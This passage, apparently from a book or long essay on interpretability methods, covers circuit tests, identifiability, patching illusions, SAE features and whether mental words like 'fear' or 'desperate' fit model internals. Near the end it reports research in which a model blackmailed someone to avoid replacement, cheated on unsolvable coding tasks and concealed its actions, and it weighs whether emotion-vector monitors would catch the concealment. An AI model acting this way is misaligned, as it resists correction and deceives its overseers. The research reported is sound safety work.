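### Random circuits in a trained model

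Random networks are little use for testing claims about how a model produces a behaviour, because they don't produce it. For example, a network that outputs nonsense can't be used to check a proposed circuit for completing sentences. Researchers can instead compare the proposed part of a trained model with randomly chosen parts of it. Tigges and colleagues did this by patching and removing random directions as well as their proposed sentiment direction.

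In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this into a formal test for circuits. They examined four circuits that other researchers had found in small transformers. One, in GPT2-small, completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Another, in the same model, completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The third continues a repeated sequence, and the fourth predicts variable names in code documentation. The team also included two circuits that programmers had built into transformers by hand, so the right answer was known.

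For each circuit, they drew 100 random circuits and measured how closely each one reproduced the full model's performance when the rest of the model ran on activations from an altered prompt. Their null hypothesis was that the proposed circuit would beat a random one less than 90% of the time. To reject it at the 5% level, a circuit had to beat at least 96 of the 100. The two GPT2-small circuits did better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two did better than random circuits containing 30%, so none of the four is likely to be an arbitrary piece of the model.

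Shi and colleagues also applied three stricter tests. They asked whether each circuit performed as well as the full model, whether removing it left nothing that tracked the model's performance, and whether every connection in it was needed. The two hand-built circuits passed all three. The sequence circuit passed the second and third, and the variable-name circuit passed only the third. The GPT2-small circuits passed none, although they had beaten much larger random circuits.

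When the team removed connections in GPT2-small by replacing their activations with those from an altered prompt, removing either circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero, so a circuit's apparent importance depended partly on how they removed it.

A proposed circuit can beat random circuits fairly easily, because a random selection of connections is unlikely to do anything useful. It can do so even if it includes many connections that don't matter along with the ones that do. The team could delete about 20% of the connections in the "Mary" circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for years, with little effect on how well either one reproduced the model's behaviour.

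## When interventions leave several explanations standing

If researchers can delete half the connections in a circuit and it reproduces a model's behaviour about as well as before, at least two circuits explain that behaviour. Comparing them with random circuits doesn't help researchers choose between them, because both would outperform most random ones. Researchers usually intervene on the network next.

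Interventions are stronger evidence than correlations because the researcher decides what changes. Suppose a network's input is 0 or 1, and three internal parts, A, B and C, each copy it. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, while C isn't connected to anything. All three parts match the output on every input, so a probe could read the output from C as accurately as from A. But setting C to 0 or 1 by hand doesn't change the output, which shows that C does nothing, and no amount of correlational data could have shown that. Interventions rule out C, but they can still lead researchers to choose wrongly between A and B.

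### An output with two causes

When the input is 1, A and B are both on. Removing either one alone (setting it to 0) doesn't change the output, because the other keeps it on.

A researcher might look for the smallest working circuit by removing parts one at a time. She removes A, sees no change and leaves it out. With A gone, removing B turns the output off, so she keeps B and reports it as the circuit. A colleague who starts by removing B reports A instead. Each then removes everything outside the reported circuit and still gets the right output for both inputs. Both circuits are sufficient and minimal, but they are incompatible because each implies that the other's only part is unused.

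If the two researchers compared results, they would see that the A circuit can't explain why the output stays the same when A is removed. But the researcher who reported B couldn't see this problem from her own results alone, because removing A has no effect whether A is unused or has a backup. To tell which is true, she needs to turn A on when it would normally be off, by patching A's activation from a run with input 1 into a run with input 0.

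| Test | Network's output | If only A is used | If only B is used | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, nothing changed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, nothing changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation that includes both parts is right in every row.

### A definition of identifiability

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which contains a version of this example, uses it to introduce a term from statistics. A problem is identifiable if the available evidence fits only one answer, up to harmless differences. To apply this to interpretability, researchers have to specify three things:

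- a query distribution μ, which says what questions the explanation must answer and how much each counts, such as what the network outputs after a given intervention;
- a set of admissible explanations E, such as all circuits or all linear probes;
- an error measure D, which compares an explanation's answer with what the network actually does.

The expected error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q drawn from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

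The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest L, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore.

In the example, E contains four circuits: A, B, both and neither. Let D be the share of wrong outputs, and let inputs 0 and 1 be equally common. If μ covers only the normal output, L is 0 for A, for B and for both together, so the task is not identifiable. Suppose instead that half of the questions concern the normal output, a quarter the output after A is set to 1, and a quarter the output after B is set to 1. The A circuit is wrong on half of the questions where B is set to 1, so its error is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The B circuit has the same error, but the circuit with both parts still has none, so the task is now identifiable.

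More data on the original question would not have distinguished the three circuits, because they agree on every normal input, but asking different questions can. Adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but considering more explanations can increase it.

The paper distinguishes two causes of non-identifiability. In underspecification, the admissible explanations are so flexible that many fit the evidence, as when probes with different weights label the same texts equally well. The main remedy is to admit fewer explanations. In overdetermination, the network itself has several causes, such as A and B, that can each produce the behaviour alone. The main remedy is to use a wider range of interventions. Using the wrong remedy can exclude the correct explanation, as would have happened if the two researchers had admitted only circuits with a single part.

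Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position* that "Validation is not identification." A high score shows that an explanation fits, but to identify a mechanism, researchers also need assumptions that give them reason to think no rival would fit as well. For patching, Lin and Liu list three: the circuit includes every causal pathway, the patch doesn't activate a pathway that is normally inactive, and the chosen measure captures the behaviour in question. The papers they audited often offered a good score instead of any such argument.

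### Counting the explanations of a small network

Researchers can't try every possible explanation of a large network, so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The team first searched all possible circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that was consistent with the neurons' activations. There were about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

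They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates. They searched for groups of neurons that could stand for those gates and tested each match by changing the neurons and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm required. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute up to four functions at once reduced the numbers, as one would expect if this left it with less spare capacity.

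These totals overstate the disagreement. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection, and the same algorithm counts once for each group of neurons it fits. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so there were few cases where rival explanations could differ. But the two algorithms do conflict, and both passed the intervention tests perfectly.

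It is unclear how far the result extends to language models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which had only three neurons each. A model trained on varied text may allow fewer rival explanations, though Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that someone would need to show this.

### Patching along a misleading direction

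Turning A on was informative because A takes the value 1 whenever the input is 1. But a patch can also push a network into a state it never reaches by itself. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how this can make a model appear to use a direction that it doesn't use.

Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input, x, using three hidden units. The first unit copies x, but the output ignores it. The second is always 0, although the output would count it twice if it were not. The third copies x and passes it on:

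hidden units = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch splits that difference equally between the two units. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been changed to 5, although the network normally sends nothing along this route. The patch uses the first unit's correlation with x to activate the second unit, which can affect the output but is normally dormant.

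Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT2-small. The model had to complete the sentence about Mary and John with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. The team used an automated search to find the direction in this MLP that most favoured the wrong name when patched, and ran the same search on the residual stream after layer 8.

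The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space can't affect anything later. The team therefore repeated each patch after removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions. In the table, a cut of more than 100% in the logit gap means that, on average, the patched model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

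| What the team patched | Cut in the logit gap between the names | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part of each direction that can't influence the output eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, but the residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. The paper connects this result to model editing, in which researchers change a fact the model has learned by altering a few weights. Such edits can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, so a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored.

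Some of the researchers who had developed the search method disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), they argued that the test also rejects directions that are plainly right. In the three-unit network, raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the third unit's direction has a disconnected part. They calculated that with that part removed, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

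This objection holds only if the shortened direction keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1, and rescaling the shortened direction to that length brings the output back to 5. But the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, so the three-unit network can't show whether the test works.

The reply is stronger on GPT2-small. Wu and colleagues got almost the same results, with interventions producing the intended answer 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP. They took the 4% to mean that the search had found nothing in the MLP. They also pointed out that the logit gap can halve without changing behaviour, for instance if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components often contribute to one answer, and three effects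 of this size together would flip the answer.

Both groups accept that the model uses the residual stream direction. For the MLP, the most informative result is that patching its whole activation didn't help the wrong name at all. Wu and colleagues are right that the effect of changing the direction on its own is a fact about the network, but it doesn't support the claim that the MLP normally carries the signal. The results also fit a rival explanation, in which the MLP contains two working pathways that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues judge this implausible because it would have to happen in many layers, but that argument doesn't rule it out.

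### Explanations with too much freedom

Researchers often use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements an algorithm they already have in mind. They fit an alignment map, which translates a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of these to a variable in the algorithm. They then swap those coordinates between two inputs, translate back, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The share of outputs that match is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Most researchers use only linear maps, which assumes that the network represents concepts as directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

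Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, provided four conditions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, which is true of text. Each layer must keep enough information to distinguish every input, and some activation at each layer must lead to each possible output. The network also needs enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order. Transformers seem to meet these conditions at least approximately. If a layer retains everything about the input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variable itself and then choose activations that produce the required output, so the good score reflects the map's own computation.

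The theorem only proves that a suitable map exists, so the team also checked whether training could find one. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on the same kind of task about two names. With flexible maps, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, although those models output nonsense. The theorem doesn't cover networks that can't do the task, so the problem extends beyond the cases it covers. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. In a separate experiment on a small network, a variable seemed to become hard to find in the third layer when the team used linear maps, but flexible maps found it equally well in all three layers. A claim about where a network keeps a variable can therefore depend on the kind of map used.

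The flexible maps did fail one test, in which the team used different names for training and testing. Accuracy was low, so the maps had learned something about particular names and not a general procedure. Using new inputs of a different kind is therefore a severe test even for a method that can fit almost anything. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the relevant concepts are linear. Otherwise, they know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

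Even when researchers intervene on a model, several explanations can still fit the results, a problem called underspecification. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* associates this problem mainly with methods that only predict, such as probes and SAEs.

SAEs leave open how to divide activations into features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a unique, complete list of features that can't be divided further. They took eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT2-small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which meant they added information it had missed. Others made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already represented the same information. According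 to Lin and Liu, about a third of the features were missing from the smaller SAE.

Missing features make a dictionary incomplete but not false. The findings that features can be divided are more serious. The team trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and it split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

One likely cause is the penalty that keeps most features inactive. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. An SAE with six features could describe a blue square by activating two of them, "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine features could have one for each combination and activate only "blue square". The penalty favours the nine-feature SAE, even though the network never computes "blue square" as a unit.

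Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a single correct list of features exists, and suggest trying sparse autoencoders of several sizes to see which suits the task. Whether a model is said to have a feature for Einstein then depends partly on the size of the autoencoder.

### Two accounts of networks that combine permutations

Lan and colleagues argue for better auditing by citing two reviewed papers that contradicted each other. Both papers studied small networks trained on group operations. In one such task, the network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

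Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix and, in effect, multiply the matrices. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks sort rearrangements into families called cosets, such as all the rearrangements that move the first object to the third place. The two accounts drew on different branches of group theory, and both had evidence from inside the networks.

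In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) described a structure, the ρ-set circuit, that explains much of both Chughtai's account and Stander's. It uses a small set of vectors that the matrices in Chughtai's account only rearrange among themselves. The rearrangements that send one vector to another form a coset, as in Stander's account. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also used their explanation to construct compact proofs about how well the networks perform. This is a harder test than matching activations, because a description that left out something important would be unlikely to support a useful proof.

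Lan and colleagues say the original papers couldn't be compared directly because their experimental methods differed. Further work on the same networks showed how the two accounts fit together. Explanations that appear to conflict may sometimes be different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers can't assume this in advance, since the A and B circuits were alternatives that led to different predictions.

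### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Realists about mechanisms hold that a network carries out a particular computation, even if no one can yet say which. They can reply that explanations A and B fit equally well only because researchers ran too few tests. Interpretability researchers can read every weight and set any activation, a level of access that no physicist or neuroscientist has to the systems they study. On this view, when several explanations fit, the tests are too weak and researchers should improve them. The work on permutations supports this.

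*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't dispute that such a computation exists, but argues that realists need identifiability more than anyone, because someone who claims to have found the true mechanism needs evidence that singles it out. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would provide that evidence. There may also be explanations that no experiment can tell apart. Méloux and colleagues compare these to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

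Pragmatists judge an explanation by its usefulness, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team has adopted a similar position. If a direction lets engineers steer a model reliably, a pragmatist may not care whether another direction would work too. In medicine, for example, the old theory that bad air causes disease was wrong, but its supporters promoted sanitation, which often improved health.

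An explanation can be useful for one purpose and fail for another. The bad-air theory, for example, gives no reason to boil clear, odorless water. Similarly, an engineer who trusted the A circuit and removed A to switch off the output in the first example would find the output still on. Pragmatists can accept this and test an explanation on the task they need it for, but then they have to name that task, and a score on a different one is not enough.

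Defenders of simplicity point out that scientists always have more than one theory that fits the data, and reasonably prefer the simplest. Experiments by Sutter and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. Complicated maps could match the algorithm to any network, trained or not, but simpler and simpler maps were enough as training went on. So how complicated a map has to be tells us something about what a network has learned, even if the map's accuracy alone doesn't.

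But simplicity can mislead, so it's a sensible guide to what to test next but not a substitute for testing. In the A-or-B network, the two smallest circuits are both wrong, and the correct one is larger. Preferring small circuits also doesn't help decide between A and B, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their networks either, and they doubted that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

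### What a non-unique explanation can claim

Researchers can still draw conclusions from what the surviving explanations have in common. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, calls a question identified if every mechanism that fits the evidence and the stated assumptions implies the same answer. If the mechanisms imply different answers within a limited set, the question is partially identified. McCormick writes about discoveries from observational data, but the definition applies equally well to interventions on a network.

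Failing to identify a single correct mechanism doesn't undo claims at lower levels. In GPT2-small, the direction in the residual stream still changes which name the model chooses, however many circuits could carry the signal. Explanations that interventions have ruled out also stay ruled out. For example, part C still does nothing, whichever account of A and B is right.

Researchers can't report just one of the surviving circuits as the mechanism. Before the tests that set A and B to 1, someone who knew only the network's normal outputs could truthfully have said that A, B or both carry the signal. That statement is less satisfying than a single circuit but more useful to an engineer who wants to switch the output off, because the surviving explanations differ on whether removing A is enough, but all of them imply that removing both A and B will work.

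## From measured activity to words for mental states

Researchers can know exactly what a direction does to a model's output and still misname the direction. The name doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants to suppress an output, but a claim that the direction is the model's fear, or its intention to deceive, depends on the name being right. Brain-imaging researchers faced the same problem when they used scans to infer what people were thinking or feeling.

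### Reverse inference

Imaging experiments usually support statements of the form "if a person uses mental process X, brain region Z becomes active". In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack criticised an "epidemic" of reasoning in the opposite direction, which he called reverse inference. A researcher sees activity in region Z and concludes that the people in the study were using process X, because earlier studies found activity there when people used X. For example, one team scanned mother rats and found more activity in the striatum, a region linked to reward, when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

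The conclusion doesn't follow, because other processes may activate the same region. Poldrack admitted that his own papers contained such inferences. In *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?*, he and Wagner had even recommended reverse inference as a way for brain scans to inform psychology, if researchers already understood the region well.

A logically invalid inference can still provide evidence. Bayes's theorem, used earlier to compare easy and severe tests, shows how much. Here the starting probability is the base rate of the process, and the evidence is activity in the region instead of a passed test.

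Suppose a region is active in 80% of cases where a process occurs and in 20% of other cases, and the process occurs in 10% of all cases. When the region is active, the probability that the process occurred is

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

Out of 1,000 cases, 260 show activity, but only 80 of those involve the process. Observing the activity therefore raises the probability of the process from 10% to about 31%, so the process is still more likely to be absent than present. If the process occurred in half of all cases, the probability would be 80%. It would be about 82% if the base rate stayed at 10% but the region were active in only 2% of cases without the process. Poldrack called this last property selectivity and considered it the main influence on how strong a reverse inference is.

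He estimated it for Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe traditionally associated with language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). Activity there therefore raises the probability of language processing from 50% to 69%, or from 10% to only 20% if language processing was less likely to begin with. A smaller region was more selective. However, the database sorted experiments into broad categories such as "language" and "memory", and psychologists usually want to infer something more specific.

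Researchers later trained classifiers to recognise mental processes from whole patterns of brain activity. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, accepts that these classifiers can be excellent at inferring which process a person is carrying out. But a classifier works equally well whether the activity causes the process, results from it or accompanies it, so its success doesn't show what the activity is for.

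### Features named "deception" and "fear"

A researcher who finds an SAE feature that is active on texts about lying might name it "deception". If the feature is later active while a model answers a question, the model may still be answering honestly. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and that the feature is active on 80% of deceptive answers and 2% of honest ones. Then only about 4% of the answers with an active feature are deceptive. The rest are honest, and most of them could be about fraud or spy novels. The feature would still help someone decide which answers to check, because an answer on which it is active is almost forty times as likely to be deceptive as one picked at random.

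Labels may also be too narrow. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how features that had seemed precise turned out to be vaguer. In its example, a feature thought to mean "God" might be active on any text that is vaguely religious or awe-inspiring.

Applying Bayes's theorem to fear is harder. Poldrack could count language experiments because the experimenters knew what task they had given people. To calculate the probability that a model is afraid, researchers would need cases where they knew, without relying on the feature, whether the model was afraid. They can count how often the feature is active on texts about fear, but that only lets them calculate the probability that a text is about fear.

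Even perfect selectivity may not settle what a neuron should be called. Lee and colleagues imagined a neuron that could mean "doctor" or "male" because the two always coincide in the training data. In that data, both labels have a probability of 100% when the neuron is active. But if the neuron really responds to men, and 1% of the men and 1% of the women mentioned in ordinary text are doctors, then the probability that a person is a doctor is 1% whether or not the neuron is active. Its activity would therefore give researchers no information about whether someone is a doctor.

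### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to justify the names of their measurements, because they can't check a test of anxiety against a direct reading of anxiety. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the concept it is named after. The evidence can be convergent, meaning that the score changes when the concept does or agrees with other measures of it, or discriminant, meaning that the score stays the same when only something else changes.

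High accuracy does not supply discriminant evidence. As Barez and colleagues point out, a probe for parts of speech may be responding to how common each word is. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple proof that accuracy can't detect this kind of error. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the same for the food. Compare two scores:

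s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.5N.

Under s₂, reviews that praise the service score 1 or 1.5, and the others score 0 or 0.5. Both scores therefore separate good service from bad perfectly, but s₂ also changes when only the opinion of the food changes.

Klein found the same thing in probes on two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In 90% of the training reviews, the opinions of food and service matched. Klein then tested the probes on pairs of reviews in which people had rewritten only the opinion of the food. The rewriting moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service in the Qwen probes that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one. The most accurate probes all responded fully when the service changed, so convergent evidence would not have exposed the problem.

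In another experiment, probes distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses'. Changing only the first names, pronouns and other gendered words moved the Qwen probes' occupation score by 9% to 42% of the gap between the professions. This resembles the doctor-or-male neuron, but it occurs in real models. When Klein trained probes on data in which gender and occupation were unrelated, the systematic shift mostly disappeared. Choosing probes by their accuracy on mismatched cases, such as female surgeons and male nurses, also reduced the shift, with little loss of overall accuracy. But researchers can run these checks only for alternative explanations they have thought of.

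A direction labeled "fear" might instead represent danger, since frightened characters are usually in danger. Researchers could separate the two with stories about a calm soldier under fire and a man terrified of a harmless spider.

### The charge of reification

On May 25, 2026, the Vatican presented *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV on artificial intelligence. Chris Olah (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its interpretability research, spoke at the event. He said his team kept finding unsettling things in AI models, including evidence of introspection and "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he didn't know what this meant.

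Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), in *Reify This*, used the speech to accuse interpretability researchers of reification, or treating an abstraction as a real thing. Their main precedent is *The Mismeasure of Man*, in which the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould criticised early research on IQ. Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt had used factor analysis, a method that summarises many correlated measurements with a few underlying variables, and took the main variable behind people's test scores to be intelligence itself. Gould objected that the method produces such a variable from any data. Weatherby and colleagues suggest trying it on data about oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews.

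They also cite Meehl, who later warned that in human affairs "everything is correlated with everything". Researchers can therefore nearly always find a correlation and then a story to explain it. In their view, Olah's remarks also concealed how much researchers disagree about what internal representations are and how to find them.

Much of this applies to how Sofroniew and colleagues found "emotion vectors" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged its activations over the stories for each word, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed directions that varied in unemotional text. This procedure would give a vector for almost any word, and the team says that similar methods would work for hunger or physical soreness. The vectors' two main axes correlated with human ratings of how pleasant (0.81) and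 how intense (0.66) each emotion is, but the team didn't find this surprising, since a much simpler model of word meanings might produce the same pattern. Neither the existence of the vectors nor their arrangement rules out reification.

The steering experiments are a better answer. The team had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. The ratings ran from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2465 for being trusted with something important. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Spearman had no such test, because he could not raise a person's general intelligence and see whether their test scores improved. Steering shows that these vectors are more than statistical summaries,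 but it doesn't show that they have the right names, since a direction meaning "good" might raise the ratings just as well as one meaning "blissful".

Some people in the field share the concern. The Alignment Forum essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that strong versions of the idea that models are made of features are probably untrue. One proposed safety strategy, listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe, would miss anything the list leaves out.

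### The case for mental words

Sofroniew and colleagues defend describing models in emotional terms against critics. They argue that calling a model "desperate" refers to a specific, measurable pattern that affects its behaviour. They define functional emotions as patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people influenced by an emotion and are produced by internal representations of emotion concepts.

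A mental word can also predict more than a plain description. Someone who looked only at the words that the "afraid" vector makes more likely might describe it as a direction for "panic" and "terror", which gives no reason to expect it to respond to a number. But when the team varied the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose became dangerous. In another version, the user felt great and wanted more pills, yet the "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, so it was not simply tracking the emotion the user expressed. "Danger" would have predicted both results as well as "fear" did, so the results favour an abstract concept over a list of words but don't show which concept.

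The word "desperate" led to predictions about behaviour. In one test, an early version of the model learned that it was about to be replaced and had the chance to blackmail the person responsible. It blackmailed them in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector increased blackmail, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. The vectors had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. *How emotions affect LLMs*, by Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, describes emotions as a compact vocabulary for situations, feelings and behaviour. "Desperate" links an eviction notice, a blackmail attempt and a faked solution to a programming task, which have few words in common.

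How much a word for a mental state predicts depends on how researchers define it. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker (2026)* calls an emotion vector functional if adding it to a model's activations changes the model's behaviour. Almost any large enough vector, even a random one, would meet this definition. A stricter definition would specify which behaviour has to change and in which direction.

### Criteria for belief

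Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose a more demanding definition for another mental word, under which an internal representation counts as a belief to the extent that it meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence they discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly true for facts the model should know | Probes scored over 80% on common facts, but 40% to 60% once the test included negated sentences |
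| Coherence | Readings obey logic and survive rephrasing | A method built to find consistent readings also broke down on negated sentences |
| Uniformity | One way of reading beliefs works for every subject | The direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces text | Researchers had tried reversing it in true-or-false questions, but had no test covering many kinds of task |

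The fall in accuracy shows why one criterion is not enough. The probes were first trained on sentences without negation, such as "Paris is the capital of France". They failed on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even after some training on other negated sentences. What they detected matched the truth only in sentences like the original ones. This is evidence against using the probes to detect beliefs, but the model might still have had beliefs that another method could find.

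The requirement that a model use a representation adds the most to a plain description of it. Suppose researchers find a model's representation of the sentence "Umbrellas help keep people dry" and change it so that the model represents the sentence as false. If the representation is a belief, a model that had been advising someone to take an umbrella in the rain might now recommend a newspaper instead. The plain description, "A probe labels this sentence as true", gives no reason to expect that change. But a model with the same belief would give different advice if it wanted to mislead people, so researchers also need some idea of what the model is trying to do.

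Herrmann and Levinstein say that all four criteria are matters of degree, and they set no threshold for meeting them. Anyone applying the criteria could declare success at almost any score unless they chose a threshold beforehand. Failure is still possible, because Herrmann and Levinstein would not consider it helpful to say that a model had beliefs if none of its representations met the criteria.

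### Emotions or situations

Testing a claim about emotions requires an alternative explanation that makes different predictions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes one for the vectors that Anthropic used to study Claude Mythos Preview. It suggests that the model represents features of its situation, such as how few options remain and whether anyone is watching, and that the vectors respond to these features because people describe situations in emotional language. Both explanations predict that the vectors will respond to emotional texts and that steering with them will change the model's behavior, so neither result distinguishes between the two.

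Peiris finds support for the rival explanation in Anthropic's system card. When the model was stuck on a task, the "desperate" vector became more active, then less active once the model found a way forward, even by cheating. Negative emotion vectors also made the model less likely to take destructive actions, but so did vectors for personality traits such as perfectionism. The second result is stronger evidence, because if a vector for a careful personality has the same effect, the effect doesn't depend on emotion. The "satisfied" vector also became more active as the model presented an incorrect proof, which Peiris considers anomalous if the vector represents an emotion. This example is weaker, because people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

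The two accounts could lead to different predictions about episodes where the model hid what it had done. The system card reports that SAE features for concealment were active in these episodes, but gives no readings from the emotion vectors. Peiris suggests taking those readings. If they stayed flat while the concealment features were strongly active, a monitor based on the emotion vectors would miss some of the behaviour that matters most for safety. That result would not refute the claim that desperation makes cheating more likely, since people can also hide things calmly.

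### Restating the claim without the mental word

Peiris's comparison suggests a test that researchers can apply to any claim of this kind:

1. State the claim with the mental word.
2. Restate it without the word, using only what researchers measured or changed.
3. Ask which predictions follow from the original claim but not from the restatement.

| Mental claim | Restatement | Prediction lost |
|---|---|---|
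| The model believes that Paris is in France | A probe labels the sentence as true | The label survives rephrasing, and reversing it changes the model's travel advice |
| The model is deceiving the user | A "deception" feature is active on the answer | The model gives a different answer when it has no reason to mislead |
| The model cheated because it was desperate | Adding a vector from stories about desperate people increases cheating | Other desperate acts, such as accepting a terrible bargain, also increase |
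| The model feels uneasy | An "uneasy" vector is active and affects the output | None that anyone has specified |

If restating the claim without the mental word loses a definite prediction, researchers can test that prediction. If nothing is lost, the word may still be a convenient abbreviation, but it adds no finding. The claim about feeling uneasy concerns phenomenal consciousness, so it needs a theory that links experience to something measurable. Olah's phrase "functionally mirror" avoids that claim but leaves open which functions of fear or grief he means. His mention of introspection likewise needs criteria for what counts as introspection.

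Researchers need to write down both versions of a claim, one with the mental word and one without it, before they see the results. Otherwise, a sceptic could add each successful prediction to the version without the word and say that the word had contributed nothing. Someone defending a word like "desperate" could also decide afterwards that whatever the model did was what a desperate person would do.

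Suppose a sceptic restates "desperate" as "has few options left". A chess puzzle with only one legal move leaves few options, but nothing is at stake. If the "desperate" vector were as active on the puzzle as on an eviction notice, the sceptic's description would fit better. If it were inactive, the sceptic might try "has few options left and a lot to lose", and researchers would need a new case to distinguish that from "desperate". After enough revisions, the sceptic's description might predict everything that "desperate" does. It would then be a functional definition of desperation, and the two sides would disagree only about whether to use the word.

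## Tests of whether language models can introspect

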